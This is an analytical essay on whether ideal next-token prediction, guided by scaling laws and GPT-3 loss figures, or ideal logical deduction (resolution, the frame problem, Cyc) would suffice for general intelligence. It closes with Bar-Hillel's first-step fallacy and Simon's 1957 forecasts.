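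The paper projected that under balanced scaling, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens of text, and one with ten trillion parameters about 216 trillion. It described even the smaller amount as far beyond what developers then used. The improvement premise includes the assumption that people can obtain enough text, which the formula can't establish.

The value of E is an extrapolation, because nobody has trained a model with unlimited parameters and data. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted scaling laws with a floor to images, video and mathematics. They treated the floor as the entropy of the data, which required assuming that an infinitely large Transformer could model the data exactly. If Transformers of any size would miss some patterns, the fitted floor includes the loss from missing them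 as well as the true randomness. Models with a billion parameters came close to the floor for images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, but Henighan and colleagues couldn't get a meaningful estimate of the floor for language.

The floor also depends on the information available to the predictor. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defines the floor as the uncertainty that remains given the available context. The next word of a diary may be unpredictable from the earlier entries but obvious to someone who spent the day with the writer. A model at the floor would therefore be perfect only at using the text it was given.

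### Why a small fall might matter

Kaplan and colleagues gave a reason to measure progress by the loss's distance from the floor. Adding random tokens to every text would raise every model's loss by the same amount, but the models would be no worse at predicting the rest. Suppose the floor is 1.69 nats and the loss falls from 1.80 to 1.75. The total loss has fallen by less than 3%, but its distance from the floor has fallen from 0.11 to 0.06, or by 45%. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that even a small decrease in this distance might bring a significant improvement in quality.

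Henighan and colleagues found some support for this outside language. They took models trained to predict images and trained them further to name the objects in photographs. Larger models kept getting better at naming objects even at sizes where their loss at predicting images was levelling off near its minimum, so the last small gains in prediction seem to have been useful. Their experiment with mathematical problems was less encouraging. Larger models did better on problems harder than those in training, but size made no difference among models that did equally well on the training problems.

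Scaling laws also become less accurate far from the data they were fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in computation between the smaller and larger runs grew.

Until recently nobody could explain the exponents in these laws. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for data from two statistics of a text collection: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as they get further apart, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the preceding context gets longer. The predictions closely matched experiments on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. A researcher can measure both statistics without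 knowing whether a given pattern in the text reflects reasoning or a common phrase, so a theory can accurately predict how fast loss falls without predicting which abilities a model gains as it does.

### GPT-3 as evidence, and a mistake about units

Before GPT-3, gwern had several practical doubts about the pretraining thesis. Learning the subtle patterns might require more text than exists, or models 100 orders of magnitude larger. The networks might also be unable to learn abstraction at any size. GPT-3 resolved these doubts for gwern, because a simple model trained on ordinary web text could follow instructions and pick up tasks from a few examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the trend in loss continued for two more orders of magnitude of computation with little deviation. The paper also addresses the concern that lower loss might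 reflect only trivial details of the training text, citing gains on a wide range of language tasks.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, gwern concluded that loss had roughly halved to produce this improvement, from about 3.3 for GPT-2, the previous model, to about 1.73 for GPT-3. But the two figures appear to be in different units. The GPT-2 figure is log₂ 10, which is in bits. The GPT-3 figure comes from the formula 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where C is the computation used in training. Henighan and colleagues write the same formula as (C / (3.47 × 10⁸))^(−0.048) and give its units as nats per token. The two forms agree because (3.47 × 10⁸)^0.048 is 2.57.

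| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As gwern compared them | 3.32 (bits) | 1.73 (nats) | 48% |
| Both in nats per token | 2.30 | 1.73 | 25% |
| Both in bits per token | 3.32 | 2.50 | 25% |

As an independent check, Kaplan and colleagues' formula relating loss to model size gives 2.30 nats for GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, which matches the corrected figure.

GPT-3 is just as impressive after the correction, which could even help gwern's case, since a smaller fall in loss had brought the same new abilities. But the correction does affect the forecast. Gwern calculated that if the trend continued for another thousandfold increase in computation, the loss would drop to about 1.24, a further fall of almost 30%. That fall looked smaller than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but measured in the same units it would have been slightly larger in percentage terms.

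The forecast also relied on a curve with no minimum loss. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their law for computation would eventually predict a lower loss than their law for data allowed. The two laws met at about 1.7 nats per token, which Kaplan and colleagues offered as a very uncertain guess at the entropy of language. A loss of 1.24 is well below both that guess and the later estimate of 1.69. In a note that gwern called irresponsible extrapolation, the same curve reached a guessed human level of 0.86 nats with 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation, at a cost of about $10 trillion. If the minimum loss is anywhere near 1.7, no amount of computation would reach 0.86. The comparison is rough because the estimates come from different texts, divided into tokens in different ways.

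Converting the losses to bits per character also reveals a problem with the human benchmark. Kaplan and colleagues' web text has about 4.3 characters per token, so GPT-3's loss is about 0.58 bits per character. *Scaling Language Models* reports a measured 0.62 bits per byte for GPT-3 on a similar collection of web pages. Both figures are below the 0.7 that gwern gives for people, and gwern asks how anyone could deny that a model below 0.7 "truly understands everything". GPT-3 meets that standard, but nobody believes it understood everything.

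The most likely explanation is that the two numbers measure different things. Figures for people go back to Claude Shannon, who asked people to guess the next character of a text and estimated the entropy of English at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. A model can make up for poor understanding by memorising names, formats and stock phrases that no person would remember. Loss also varies between kinds of text: GPT-3's was 0.80 bits per byte on one collection of books and 1.37 on a set of computer-generated mathematics problems. A fair comparison would need people and models to predict the same passages, and even then equal average scores could hide large differences in what each gets wrong.

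### Whether models improve soon enough

The argument for scaling has four steps, and nost rejected only the last, that falling loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter. The third step, about a model that had learned every pattern in its text, seemed easy to accept because a model that can't write a textbook on an advanced branch of geometry, or play every part in a debate between leading economists, loses some accuracy on texts that contain such things. For the second step, nost saw little evidence about whether loss would fall to its lowest possible value or stop where the remaining patterns became too hard to learn.

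The fourth step relied on the observation that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. nost thought people had tested this badly. They usually typed in a few examples of a task and looked at how the model continued. To continue well, the model has to work out which task the person has in mind and then do it. A larger model may be better at the first part without being better at the second, so such tests can exaggerate how much scaling has added.

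They can also underestimate what a model can do. GPT-3 learned to continue texts by people of every level of ability, so it was trained in part to reproduce the mistakes an author would probably make. nost compared prompting with testing a mouse in a maze that has no food at the end. The remedy is to train the model a little further on the task itself, so that it is rewarded for using whatever abilities it has.

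Researchers had done that with BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, and on most tasks it then did about as well as GPT-3 did from examples in a prompt. nost thought that either GPT-3 had much more ability than prompting revealed, or a 500-fold increase in size had added very little. nost later pointed to a new tuning method that let GPT models match BERT models of similar size, but knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

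This criticism weakened the evidence for the fourth step but did not refute the step. The comparison with BERT-Large also left out that BERT-Large needed separate training for each task, whereas GPT-3 could switch tasks when the prompt changed, a difference that matters for general intelligence. Later measurements of loss and ability are better evidence on the question than a comparison of two models from 2019 and 2020.

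### What a perfect predictor of the web would write

Another objection applies even if loss falls to its minimum, because a perfect predictor of web pages reproduces their errors. Suppose 30% of the web pages that answer some medical question get it wrong. A perfect predictor gives the wrong answer a probability of 30% and has an average loss of 0.88 bits. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 99% has an average loss of 2.00 bits, so pretraining would lower that probability.

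Questions that nobody has answered are harder still. If a prompt reads "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is", a good predictor of today's web would continue with "still unknown" or an advertisement for a supplement, even if its parameters contained enough knowledge to work out a cure. Starting the prompt with "from a medical textbook published in 2050" might not help, since most web pages that begin that way are fiction.

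Prediction and truthfulness can still improve together for a long time, because a weak model makes many errors that no human writer would make. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Chinchilla answered 43.6% of the questions correctly and Gopher answered 29.5%. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* takes this as a sign that better modelling of the training text can improve truthfulness by itself. The objection applies later, once most of the remaining errors are ones that the human writers made themselves.

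A fixed collection of text also limits what a model can learn about causes. Suppose two lamps are always both on or both off. Lamp A may control lamp B, or B may control A, and both hypotheses give the same probability to every observation. Someone in the room could unscrew one bulb and see what happens to the other lamp. A predictor that only receives records of the lamps would never change its starting probabilities for the two hypotheses, however many records it saw. The dogmatic version of AIXI couldn't find out whether hell existed for the same reason. Text is better than bare records because it includes reports of experiments in which people did unscrew the bulb, but the model can't run an experiment that nobody has done.

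Defenders reply that predicting authors may require modelling how they think. A physicist's next sentence depends on the physicist's reasoning, and a model that could follow this reasoning on new problems would have the physicist's ability, whether or not it also predicted the physicist's slips. Predicting a mistake often requires knowing the right answer too. A teacher, for example, uses the right answer to guess how a particular pupil will go wrong. On this view, a perfect predictor has the abilities of every author it predicts, and the errors in its output come from its choice of which author to continue.

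The reply is fairly convincing for abilities that people already have and use in writing. General intelligence here means roughly the human range, so a model doesn't have to cure Alzheimer's disease to qualify. The reply is less convincing for physical skills and knowledge that people rarely put into words, because text contains little evidence of them.

The reply is weaker for abilities beyond those of any author. Sutskever suggested asking a good enough model what a person of great insight would do, even if no such person exists. The model would have to extrapolate, and low loss on existing text does little to restrict how. Even a predictor with no excess loss could predict anything in situations its training never covered, as Suwandi showed for agents.

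Knowledge inside a model may also be hard to extract. If the model gives a correct new idea a probability of one in a billion, a user needs about 30 bits of extra information to single it out. A prompt could supply them, but writing that prompt might take almost as much insight as having the idea. The user could instead generate billions of answers and check them all, but this works only where each check takes little time or compute. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards relies on such checks, but it adds a second kind of training, whereas the pretraining argument was for scaling next-token prediction.

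### Choosing the text

Developers have never trained their models on a random sample of everything people write. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes how the GPT-3 team filtered a large crawl of the web and added books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users recommended. The recommended pages made up about 4% of the collected tokens but 22% of the training mix, because the team considered them higher quality.

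Choices like this affect how soon a model learns a rare ability. The ability to spot flawed proofs lowered the average loss by 0.00001 bits per character when a text called for it once in a million characters. If developers make such passages a hundred times more common, the ability lowers the loss by 0.001 bits per character, and training puts much more pressure on the model to learn it early. A model trained on unfiltered web text may learn a great deal about celebrity gossip, broken page code and the habits of forums before it learns much advanced mathematics. A smaller model trained on well-chosen text can therefore outperform a larger one on the tasks its developers care about.

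How hard a text is for people to read is also a poor guide to a model's loss on it. A proof may be hard to follow, but each step restricts what can come next, so a model that has learned the mathematics can predict it well. A stranger's blog is easy to read but full of names, digressions and odd word choices that nobody could predict. Reducing loss on blogs may take a lot of model capacity but bring little of the ability people want from a general system.

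Better data make the improvement premise easier to defend for any particular skill, but they change the argument. In the original version, developers did not have to decide what the model should learn, because the web contained everything and the model would learn it with enough scale. If developers have to collect or commission examples of each skill they want, then part of the progress comes from their choices, and a lower loss on the new text can't be compared with the loss on the old text.

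Scaling also depends on engineering that the formulas assume. In a deep network, the signals that adjust the parameters can fade or grow out of control, and some training methods stop improving the model long before the data run out. The training code may also leak information about the next token into the input. A small model may be unable to use it, while a large one learns to copy the answer and becomes useless at real prediction. The smooth curves describe networks in which engineers have already solved these problems, and each large increase in size can bring new ones.

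To get curated text, developers can pay mathematicians to write out their reasoning or programmers to record how they fix a fault, and a model can learn from thousands of such examples. But developers can't buy worked examples for a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

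## Perfect logical reasoning as the ideal

The reasoning version of the scaling argument is older than language models. Researchers in logic-based AI planned to write what people know as statements in a formal language and have a program derive what follows and act on the results. A perfect program of this kind would derive every consequence of the statements it was given. The programs of the 1950s derived only a few, so progress seemed to require more facts and faster deduction.

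### The first programs

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the Logic Theorist to find proofs in propositional logic, which deals with whole statements joined by words like "and", "or" and "not". It worked backwards from a theorem, searching for statements that would imply it, and used rules of thumb to decide what to try. It proved 38 of the 52 theorems the team gave it from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic.

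In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) points out that a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes without any rules of thumb. Propositional logic is unusually easy in that a program can always determine whether a formula is a theorem, because there are only finitely many combinations of true and false to check. A formula with five basic statements, for example, has 2⁵ = 32. Wang's method was cleverer than listing the combinations, but it also always finishes.

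Newell, Shaw and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, was meant to work on any subject. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked an action that would reduce the difference, and repeated this until no difference was left. It solved the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat for two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. Each situation can be described by the number of missionaries on the left bank (zero to three), the number of cannibals there (zero to three) and the side the boat is on, which gives only 32 situations, some of them forbidden. But a person had to choose this description, list the actions and say which differences each action reduces. Dreyfus reports that by 1962 Newell admitted that most of the problems of organising such programs were still at least partly unsolved.

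John McCarthy's "Programs with Common Sense" (1958) proposed a program called the advice taker, which people could improve by telling it facts instead of rewriting it. In his example, the program starts with the facts that its user is at a desk at home, that a car is also at home, and that the home and the airport are in the same county. It also has general rules about walking and driving. The user wants to be at the airport, and the program deduces that the user should first walk to the car.

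McCarthy noted that people can't have a separate memory for every trip they could make. A county with 1,000 known places has 499,500 pairs of places, but one general rule about driving covers them all. A deductive program could therefore derive far more facts than anyone had stored in its memory, unlike the program that predicts text by looking up passages in a table.

### A proof by resolution

McCarthy's rules refer to any person and any place, so they need first-order logic, which adds objects, relations between them, and the words "every" and "some". Robinson's *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965) gave computers a method for reasoning in this logic with a single rule of inference, called resolution.

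Resolution works on clauses, which are lists of statements where at least one must be true. If one clause contains a statement and another contains its denial, resolution removes both and joins what is left. For example, "it is raining or the sprinkler is on" and "it is not raining or the road is wet" give "the sprinkler is on or the road is wet". To prove a conclusion, the program adds the conclusion's denial to the premises and looks for a contradiction.

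The following proof uses McCarthy's relation "at" to show that the desk is in the county.

| | Clause | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | not At(x, y), or not At(y, z), or At(x, z) | Rule: if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z |
| 2 | At(desk, home) | Fact |
| 3 | At(home, county) | Fact |
| 4 | not At(desk, county) | Denial of the conclusion |
| 5 | not At(desk, y), or not At(y, county) | 1 and 4, with x = desk and z = county |
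| 6 | not At(home, county) | 2 and 5, with y = home |
| 7 | (empty) | 3 and 6 |

Clause 4 negates the last alternative in clause 1 when x is the desk and z is the county. Cancelling them leaves clause 5, which means that no place y both contains the desk and lies in the county. The home contains the desk by clause 2, so it can't be in the county, which is clause 6. Clause 6 contradicts clause 3, and cancelling them leaves the last clause with no alternatives, so it can't be true. If the premises are true, the denial in clause 4 must therefore be false.

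In step 5 the program did not have to guess what y was, because Robinson's procedure for matching statements, called unification, fills in variables only as much as a step requires. Earlier methods first replaced the variables with particular objects, then looked for contradictions. With 1,000 places, the three variables in clause 1 would give a billion versions of that clause alone.

One of Robinson's examples is far harder for the older methods. It has only two clauses, but they contain functions, which build new terms out of old ones, as "the successor of" builds 1 out of 0. The older methods would start from a single object and add terms layer by layer, bringing the total to 6, then 301, then about 27 million, then about 2 × 10²², and then more than 10⁶⁰. The contradiction first appears at this last stage, whereas resolution finds it in one step.

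### What completeness guarantees

Robinson proved that resolution is complete. If the premises contradict the negation of the conclusion, repeatedly applying the rule to every pair of clauses, including the new ones, will produce the empty clause after a finite number of rounds. The search will therefore eventually find a proof of any conclusion that follows from the premises, given enough time and memory.

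A statement follows from a set of premises if it is true in every possible situation in which the premises are true. Completeness guarantees a proof of every such statement, but not of every truth. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a program could list leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. Those truths don't follow from the axioms, so his result is compatible with completeness.

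Completeness also doesn't limit how long it can take to find a proof. In 1936 Alonzo Church proved that no program can always determine whether a conclusion follows from given premises in first-order logic. Suppose we could compute, from the length of a problem, the longest time needed to find a proof. A program could then search for that long and, if it found nothing, report that there was no proof. Church ruled out such a program, so for any computable time limit, some valid conclusion takes longer to prove.

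For the same reason, a search for a proof that does not exist may never end. Robinson gives a simple example with two clauses: 0 is a number, and if x is a number, so is its successor. They are consistent, but a program looking for a contradiction will derive that 1 is a number, then 2, and so on forever. A person can see that this is pointless, and Robinson found a test that lets a program detect this. If a clause has an alternative that nothing in the other clauses could cancel, the program can safely delete the clause. Here it deletes both clauses and stops because none are left. Such tests settle many more problems, but by Church's theorem no collection of them settles every problem.

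A theorem prover nevertheless approximates its ideal well in a way that computable predictors do not. An estimate of Solomonoff's prediction may get worse before it gets better, whereas a prover that runs for longer only adds to the valid conclusions it has already found, because a correct proof stays correct. Given enough time, it will find every valid conclusion.

### The combinatorial explosion

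Searching for a proof can take a very long time. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the program has 10 possible moves at each. There are 10²⁰ paths, and a computer that checks a billion a second needs about 3,200 years to check them all. A computer a thousand times faster needs about three years, but a proof three steps longer would bring the time back to 3,200 years, because each step multiplies the number of paths by ten.

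| Steps in the proof | Time with 10 choices a step | Time with 2 choices a step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 seconds | 1 microsecond |
| 20 | 3,200 years | 1 millisecond |
| 30 | 32 trillion years | 1 second |
| 40 | 3 × 10²³ years | 18 minutes |

These times are for checking every path. Real provers are faster because different paths often lead to the same clause, which a program need not explore twice. But the work multiplies even in the small proof about the desk. Applying resolution once to every pair of the original four clauses gives six new ones (ignoring some special cases). One of them is that anything at the desk is at home, which is true but doesn't help the proof. Another extends the rule from chains of three places to chains of four, and the program can keep extending it to longer chains without limit. Robinson called the direct use of his theorem very inefficient, and he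 ended the paper with ways to reduce the search.

The table shows that guidance helps much more than speed. A program that can discard eight of the ten moves at each step finishes the 20-step search in a millisecond. But logic does not determine which eight to discard, since all ten may be valid. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, recall that many researchers in the 1970s hoped to discover one very powerful search method. No such method appeared. The systems that did solve hard problems, known as expert systems, relied on knowledge of a particular subject, such as which tests to consider for a given symptom. Language models that prove theorems get their guidance from training instead.

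Most valid conclusions are useless. For example, "the desk is at home" implies that the desk is at home or the moon is made of cheese, along with infinitely many similar conclusions. An ideal reasoner could draw all of them and still have time for the useful ones, but a real program has to choose. Jon Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, argues that this choice can't depend on beliefs alone, because a conclusion is worth drawing only if it serves some purpose. Two agents with the same beliefs could be "intelligent or stupid, competent or comatose, depending on their motivations". A perfect predictor also lacks goals, but a person can make up for that by asking it good questions, whereas a theorem prover given a good question still has to choose among the steps towards the answer.

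### Where the premises come from

A computer fast enough to draw every valid conclusion at once would be superhuman at mathematics, and it would play perfect chess if we gave it the rules. Without any facts about the weather, it could conclude only that it is raining or it isn't. Valid reasoning preserves the truth of its premises, but logic alone supplies only statements that would be true whatever the world was like.

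False premises are worse than missing ones, because perfect reasoning draws further false conclusions from them. In *Discussion of the Paper*, a record of the debate after McCarthy's talk, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel attacked the rule used in the proof above. If "at" means "right next to", then A can be next to B and B next to C without A being next to C. A program that accepted the rule would prove that everything is next to everything. McCarthy replied that he used "at" only for the relation between a place and a larger place that contains it, which makes the rule true.

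Bar-Hillel's deeper objection was that the advice taker's conclusion, "Walk to your car", did not follow from the premises in any serious sense. A taxi might be cheaper, or the traveller might do better to cancel the flight. The example did not even mention the time. He said that making the deduction sound would increase its complexity by "many orders of magnitude". He also doubted that any program could pick out the facts relevant to a given problem from millions of stored facts.

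McCarthy answered that the logic was meant to be faultless even though nobody could guarantee the premises, and that the airport example was meant for studying kinds of reasoning, not for practical use. He accepted that practical problems would need a more complex model, but he thought the simple one already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that solving them there would make it easy to add complexity. This is the improvement premise in its logical form. Bar-Hillel thought it was a gross exaggeration to say McCarthy was well on the way.

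McCarthy later called Bar-Hillel's kind of worry the qualification problem, and put it first in *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986). A rule such as "if you drive to the airport, you will get there" has exceptions for flat tyres, closed roads and empty fuel tanks, and nobody can list them all. The rule is false if it leaves them out, but if the program must rule out every one before applying the rule, it will never be able to use it.

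A defender of sufficiency can reply that uncertainty belongs in the premises. The rules of probability are mathematics, so a program can deduce that an outcome has a probability of 98%, given certain starting probabilities and evidence. In the example with three hypotheses about a sequence of bits, the probabilities after each bit followed by arithmetic. A perfect reasoner could therefore learn from experience if its premises included rules for updating on evidence. But the list of hypotheses and their starting weights are also premises, and a reasoner with a bad list will make valid deductions from it forever. This defense adds a predictor to the reasoning ideal, and the predictor's merits depend on the same factors as in the prediction version.

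### Stating what stays the same

Even in a small, fully known world, describing actions in logic turned out to be surprisingly hard. *Frame Problem* (Lormand, 1998) gives the example of a lamp. One rule is that pressing the switch changes whether the lamp is lit, and another is that selling the lamp changes who owns it. Suppose Anna owns the lamp and presses the switch. A person assumes she still owns it. A program with only these two rules can't deduce that, because they don't exclude the possibility that pressing the switch also changes who owns the lamp.

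The obvious remedy is to add a statement that pressing the switch does not change the lamp's owner, and another that selling the lamp does not change whether it is lit. A world with 100 kinds of action and 1,000 kinds of fact could need nearly 100,000 such statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* defines the frame problem as the challenge of representing what actions do without writing out all the obvious things they don't do.

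People seem to assume by default that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Ordinary logic doesn't allow such defaults because it is monotonic, so new premises never remove a conclusion. If "Tweety can fly" follows from "Tweety is a bird" and some general rules, it still follows when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. In the late 1970s, McCarthy, Doyle, Drew McDermott and others began to develop non-monotonic logics, which let a program assume that Tweety flies and withdraw that assumption later. These logics also seemed to solve the frame problem, because a program could assume as few changes as possible.

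Steve Hanks and McDermott found a simple story, known as the Yale shooting problem, for which this rule fails. Someone loads a gun, waits a moment, and fires it at Fred. Firing a loaded gun at Fred kills him. There are two ways to complete the story.

| | While waiting | On firing | Unexplained or forced changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended story | Gun stays loaded | Fred dies | 1 (Fred's death) |
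| Unintended story | Gun somehow becomes unloaded | Fred lives | 1 (the gun) |

Each story has one exception to the rule that things stay as they are, so a program that minimises changes can't rank the first above the second and can't conclude that Fred dies.

One fix is to consider the earliest moments first and prefer the story in which things stay the same for as long as possible. The gun then stays loaded during the wait, and Fred dies. But this preference fails on other stories. If someone parks a car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening, a program that delays every change will conclude, without evidence, that the thief came at the last possible moment.

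Logicists kept working on such cases. A full solution also has to handle simultaneous actions, actions with chance outcomes, gradual change and indirect effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the problem "in its technical guise, is more-or-less solved". The wider problem that philosophers took from it is still open. Someone who hears that a bridge has closed revises their plans for getting to work but not their beliefs about whales. A program with millions of stored facts would have to do the same without checking each fact for relevance.

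Non-monotonic logic also gave up part of what made Robinson's method attractive. To assume that Tweety flies, a program has to establish that its stored facts can't be used to prove that Tweety is an exception. In first-order logic, no program can always do this. A program using ordinary deduction will eventually find every valid conclusion and never have to retract one, but neither is true in general once it uses defaults. Doyle thought the difficulty came from treating defaults as logic. He proposed treating them as preferences for making particular assumptions, which a program can compute, though he would no longer call the reasoning deductive.

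### McDermott's critique

In *A critique of pure reason*, McDermott (1987) criticised a project that Patrick Hayes had launched in 1978 to write down everyday knowledge of the physical world in first-order logic. The project depended on researchers being able to write down what people know before deciding how programs should use it. That approach makes sense if most thinking consists of deduction from that knowledge, but McDermott had concluded that it does not. His change of mind mattered because he had helped to invent non-monotonic logic and had worked for years on formalising common sense.

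Someone who sees an empty soda cup might infer that somebody drank the soda. This doesn't follow from the premise "if somebody drinks the soda, the cup will be empty", because the soda might have been spilled. The person has picked the best explanation. Much of medicine and detective work relies on this kind of inference, and so does understanding what other people say. Adding the premise that a soda cup is empty only if somebody drank the soda would make the inference a deduction, but that premise would be false.

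McDermott considered six defences that logicists might offer. One was to add a metatheory, a second level of statements that tells the program how to use the first. He objected that there was nothing general to say about this idea, and that any particular case would need so much detail that "we might as well admit that we are programming after all".

The paper appeared with replies from many researchers, and several critics thought it had criticized logic too mildly. Bobrow and Stefik discuss McDermott's problem of whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain. A program would have to know how wire bends, how large the holes in keys are and what counts as holding keys securely. Logicists hoped that such facts would combine by themselves if they were all written in one language. But when Bobrow and Stefik built expert systems, they found that somebody had to put each piece of knowledge where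 the program would use it. They also found that experts leave out much of what they know until they see a program make stupid mistakes without it. Adding more facts may therefore not be enough to improve a program.

Carl Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, considered contradictions the more basic problem. Large bodies of knowledge come from many people who disagree. One engineering model of a nuclear plant may imply that it will be safe on a certain day, and another that it will not. In ordinary logic, everything follows from a single contradiction. A program using the resolution method, for example, adds the denial of the conclusion to its premises and looks for a contradiction, called the empty clause. If the premises already contain both "the plant is safe" and its denial, those two alone produce the empty clause, and the program "proves" whatever it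 was asked. Hewitt valued deduction inside a small consistent model but thought that conflicts between models needed something like debate.

McCarthy answered McDermott in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He agreed that explaining the soda cup takes more than deduction, but maintained that deduction was an essential part of it. He argued that people use a simplified model of the situation to do something very like proving that a plan will work, though they need other kinds of reasoning to choose the model and check that it fits. His group alone had already produced two solutions to the Yale shooting problem. He expected McDermott to find new puzzles and the logicists to solve them, and he bet that anyone who devised a rival language for common sense would end up reintroducing most of logic.

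He also admitted that nobody had yet written down common-sense knowledge independently of its use, and that serious problems remained even in toy worlds. He thought an adequate formalism for everyday physics would take years and "probably require a touch of genius". Logic-based AI never produced the general reasoner that McCarthy wanted. McCarthy's aims survive mostly within knowledge representation, a more specialised field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003).

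### Cyc

One project, Cyc, did try to scale up the knowledge. Expert systems of the early 1980s performed well in their own fields, but McCarthy called them "brittle" because they were hard to extend and usually could not recognise the limits of their competence. Douglas Lenat thought they lacked common sense. He had written programs that used rules of thumb to search for new mathematical concepts and tactics. They made promising discoveries at first, but stalled once they had used up the rules he had given them. Lenat concluded that a program needs an enormous stock of common sense to keep making discoveries, and he started Cyc in 1984 to provide it.

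Lenat's team wrote Cyc's knowledge base by hand, including facts so obvious that no encyclopedia states them, such as that dead people stay dead and that nobody can be in two places at once. Lenat expected the work to get easier once Cyc had enough knowledge to read ordinary text, ask about what it could not interpret, and learn most of the rest by itself.

Cyc's engineers ran into the problems critics had described and found practical ways around them. To keep contradictions from spreading, they divided the knowledge into thousands of contexts, each of which only had to be internally consistent. In the context of a novel, for example, vampires can exist. General deduction was too slow for so many facts, so they added more than a thousand specialised reasoning programs, each fast at one kind of problem. Cyc grew to tens of millions of statements, and businesses and government agencies paid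 to use it.

But Cyc never reached the stage where it could direct its own learning, and people were still adding knowledge to it when Lenat died in 2023. Four decades without the expected acceleration are substantial evidence against the improvement premise for hand-written knowledge. Nobody can rule out that Cyc needed more facts, because nobody had a law connecting the number of facts to general ability. The four decades are weaker evidence about deduction, since a system that learned its facts in some other way might use them better.

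### Which premise broke

In the reasoning version, the improvement premise failed first. The computation needed for search grew exponentially with the length of a proof, and people had to write the facts in logic, which was slow. The approximation premise held up well, because a theorem prover does exactly what its ideal does, only less of it. For predictors, the approximation premise is weaker, because Putnam's argument shows that any computable predictor misses patterns that the ideal would learn. The improvement premise has held up much better. Loss has fallen steadily as models have grown, and the training text already contains the facts, so nobody has to translate them into logic.

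Part of the difference comes from how the two tasks reward partial success. A predictor that raises the probability of the right word from 1/8 to 1/4 reduces its loss on that word by 1 bit, and training can reinforce the change that caused this. A prover that has found 19 steps of a 20-step proof still has no proof, and there may be no signal that it is closer to one than a prover following the wrong approach. So the predictor can improve through small corrections on every training sentence, while the early provers had no comparable feedback to learn from.

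Solomonoff's predictor learns facts from data, but the perfect reasoner has to be given them, or given premises about how to learn them. This makes it harder to defend the claim that perfect reasoning is sufficient for general intelligence. It also makes transfer harder. A language model learns to predict text about taxis as part of its training, but a prover that became a million times faster would still have no information about taxis unless its premises mentioned them.

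## From early success to final success

The improvement premise is a forecast. People who accept it have seen larger systems make fewer errors than smaller ones, and they expect this to continue until the errors are few enough. AI researchers have made such forecasts since the 1950s, and critics have attacked the reasoning for nearly as long.

The first-step fallacy is the mistake of treating limited early success as grounds for predicting that a whole project will succeed, when a serious obstacle may lie further on. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the critic of McCarthy's advice taker, named the fallacy, and Hubert Dreyfus took up the term. Calling something a first step already assumes that later steps lead to the goal. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who likened such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making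 progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing does bring the monkey nearer the moon, and a taller tree would bring it nearer still, but it cannot reach the moon by climbing trees.

Bar-Hillel had watched this happen in machine translation. Dreyfus quotes a report in which Bar-Hillel recalls that researchers quickly solved many problems and came to feel that a working system was close. But those were the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. In the ten years after the first mechanical dictionary, five government agencies spent about $16 million on the research, and Dreyfus still counted machine translation as the field's clearest failure.

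A simple calculation shows how the early results could mislead. Suppose a program translates 80% of words correctly and its errors are independent. It will get only about 1% of 20-word sentences entirely right. With 95% of words correct, it gets 36% of these sentences right, and with 99%, it gets 82%. A dictionary might bring a program to 80% within a year, but this would give little idea of how long the remaining improvement would take.

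### Simon's four forecasts

In November 1957, Herbert Simon, who helped build the Logic Theorist, told an audience that the world already had machines that think, learn and create. He expected their abilities to grow until they could handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He also made four forecasts for the next ten years.

| Forecast for 1967 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| A computer will be world chess champion | No program came close by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. |
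| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | None did by 1967. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which people had proposed in the 1930s. |
| A computer will write music that critics find of considerable aesthetic value | Computers were already composing in 1957, but critics did not agree that the results had such value. In the 1990s some listeners mistook a program's imitations of Bach for the real thing. |
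| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about programs | This did not happen by 1967 and still has not, though programs became a common tool in parts of psychology. |

The evidence for the forecasts was thin. In 1958 Simon and his colleagues Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required" from existing programs to reach the necessary problem-solving power. At the time, their chess program was still full of faults, and in 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. Dreyfus also checked a widely praised "new" proof that a geometry program had found. The theorem was an elementary one about isosceles triangles, and Pappus had published the same proof in about 300 AD.

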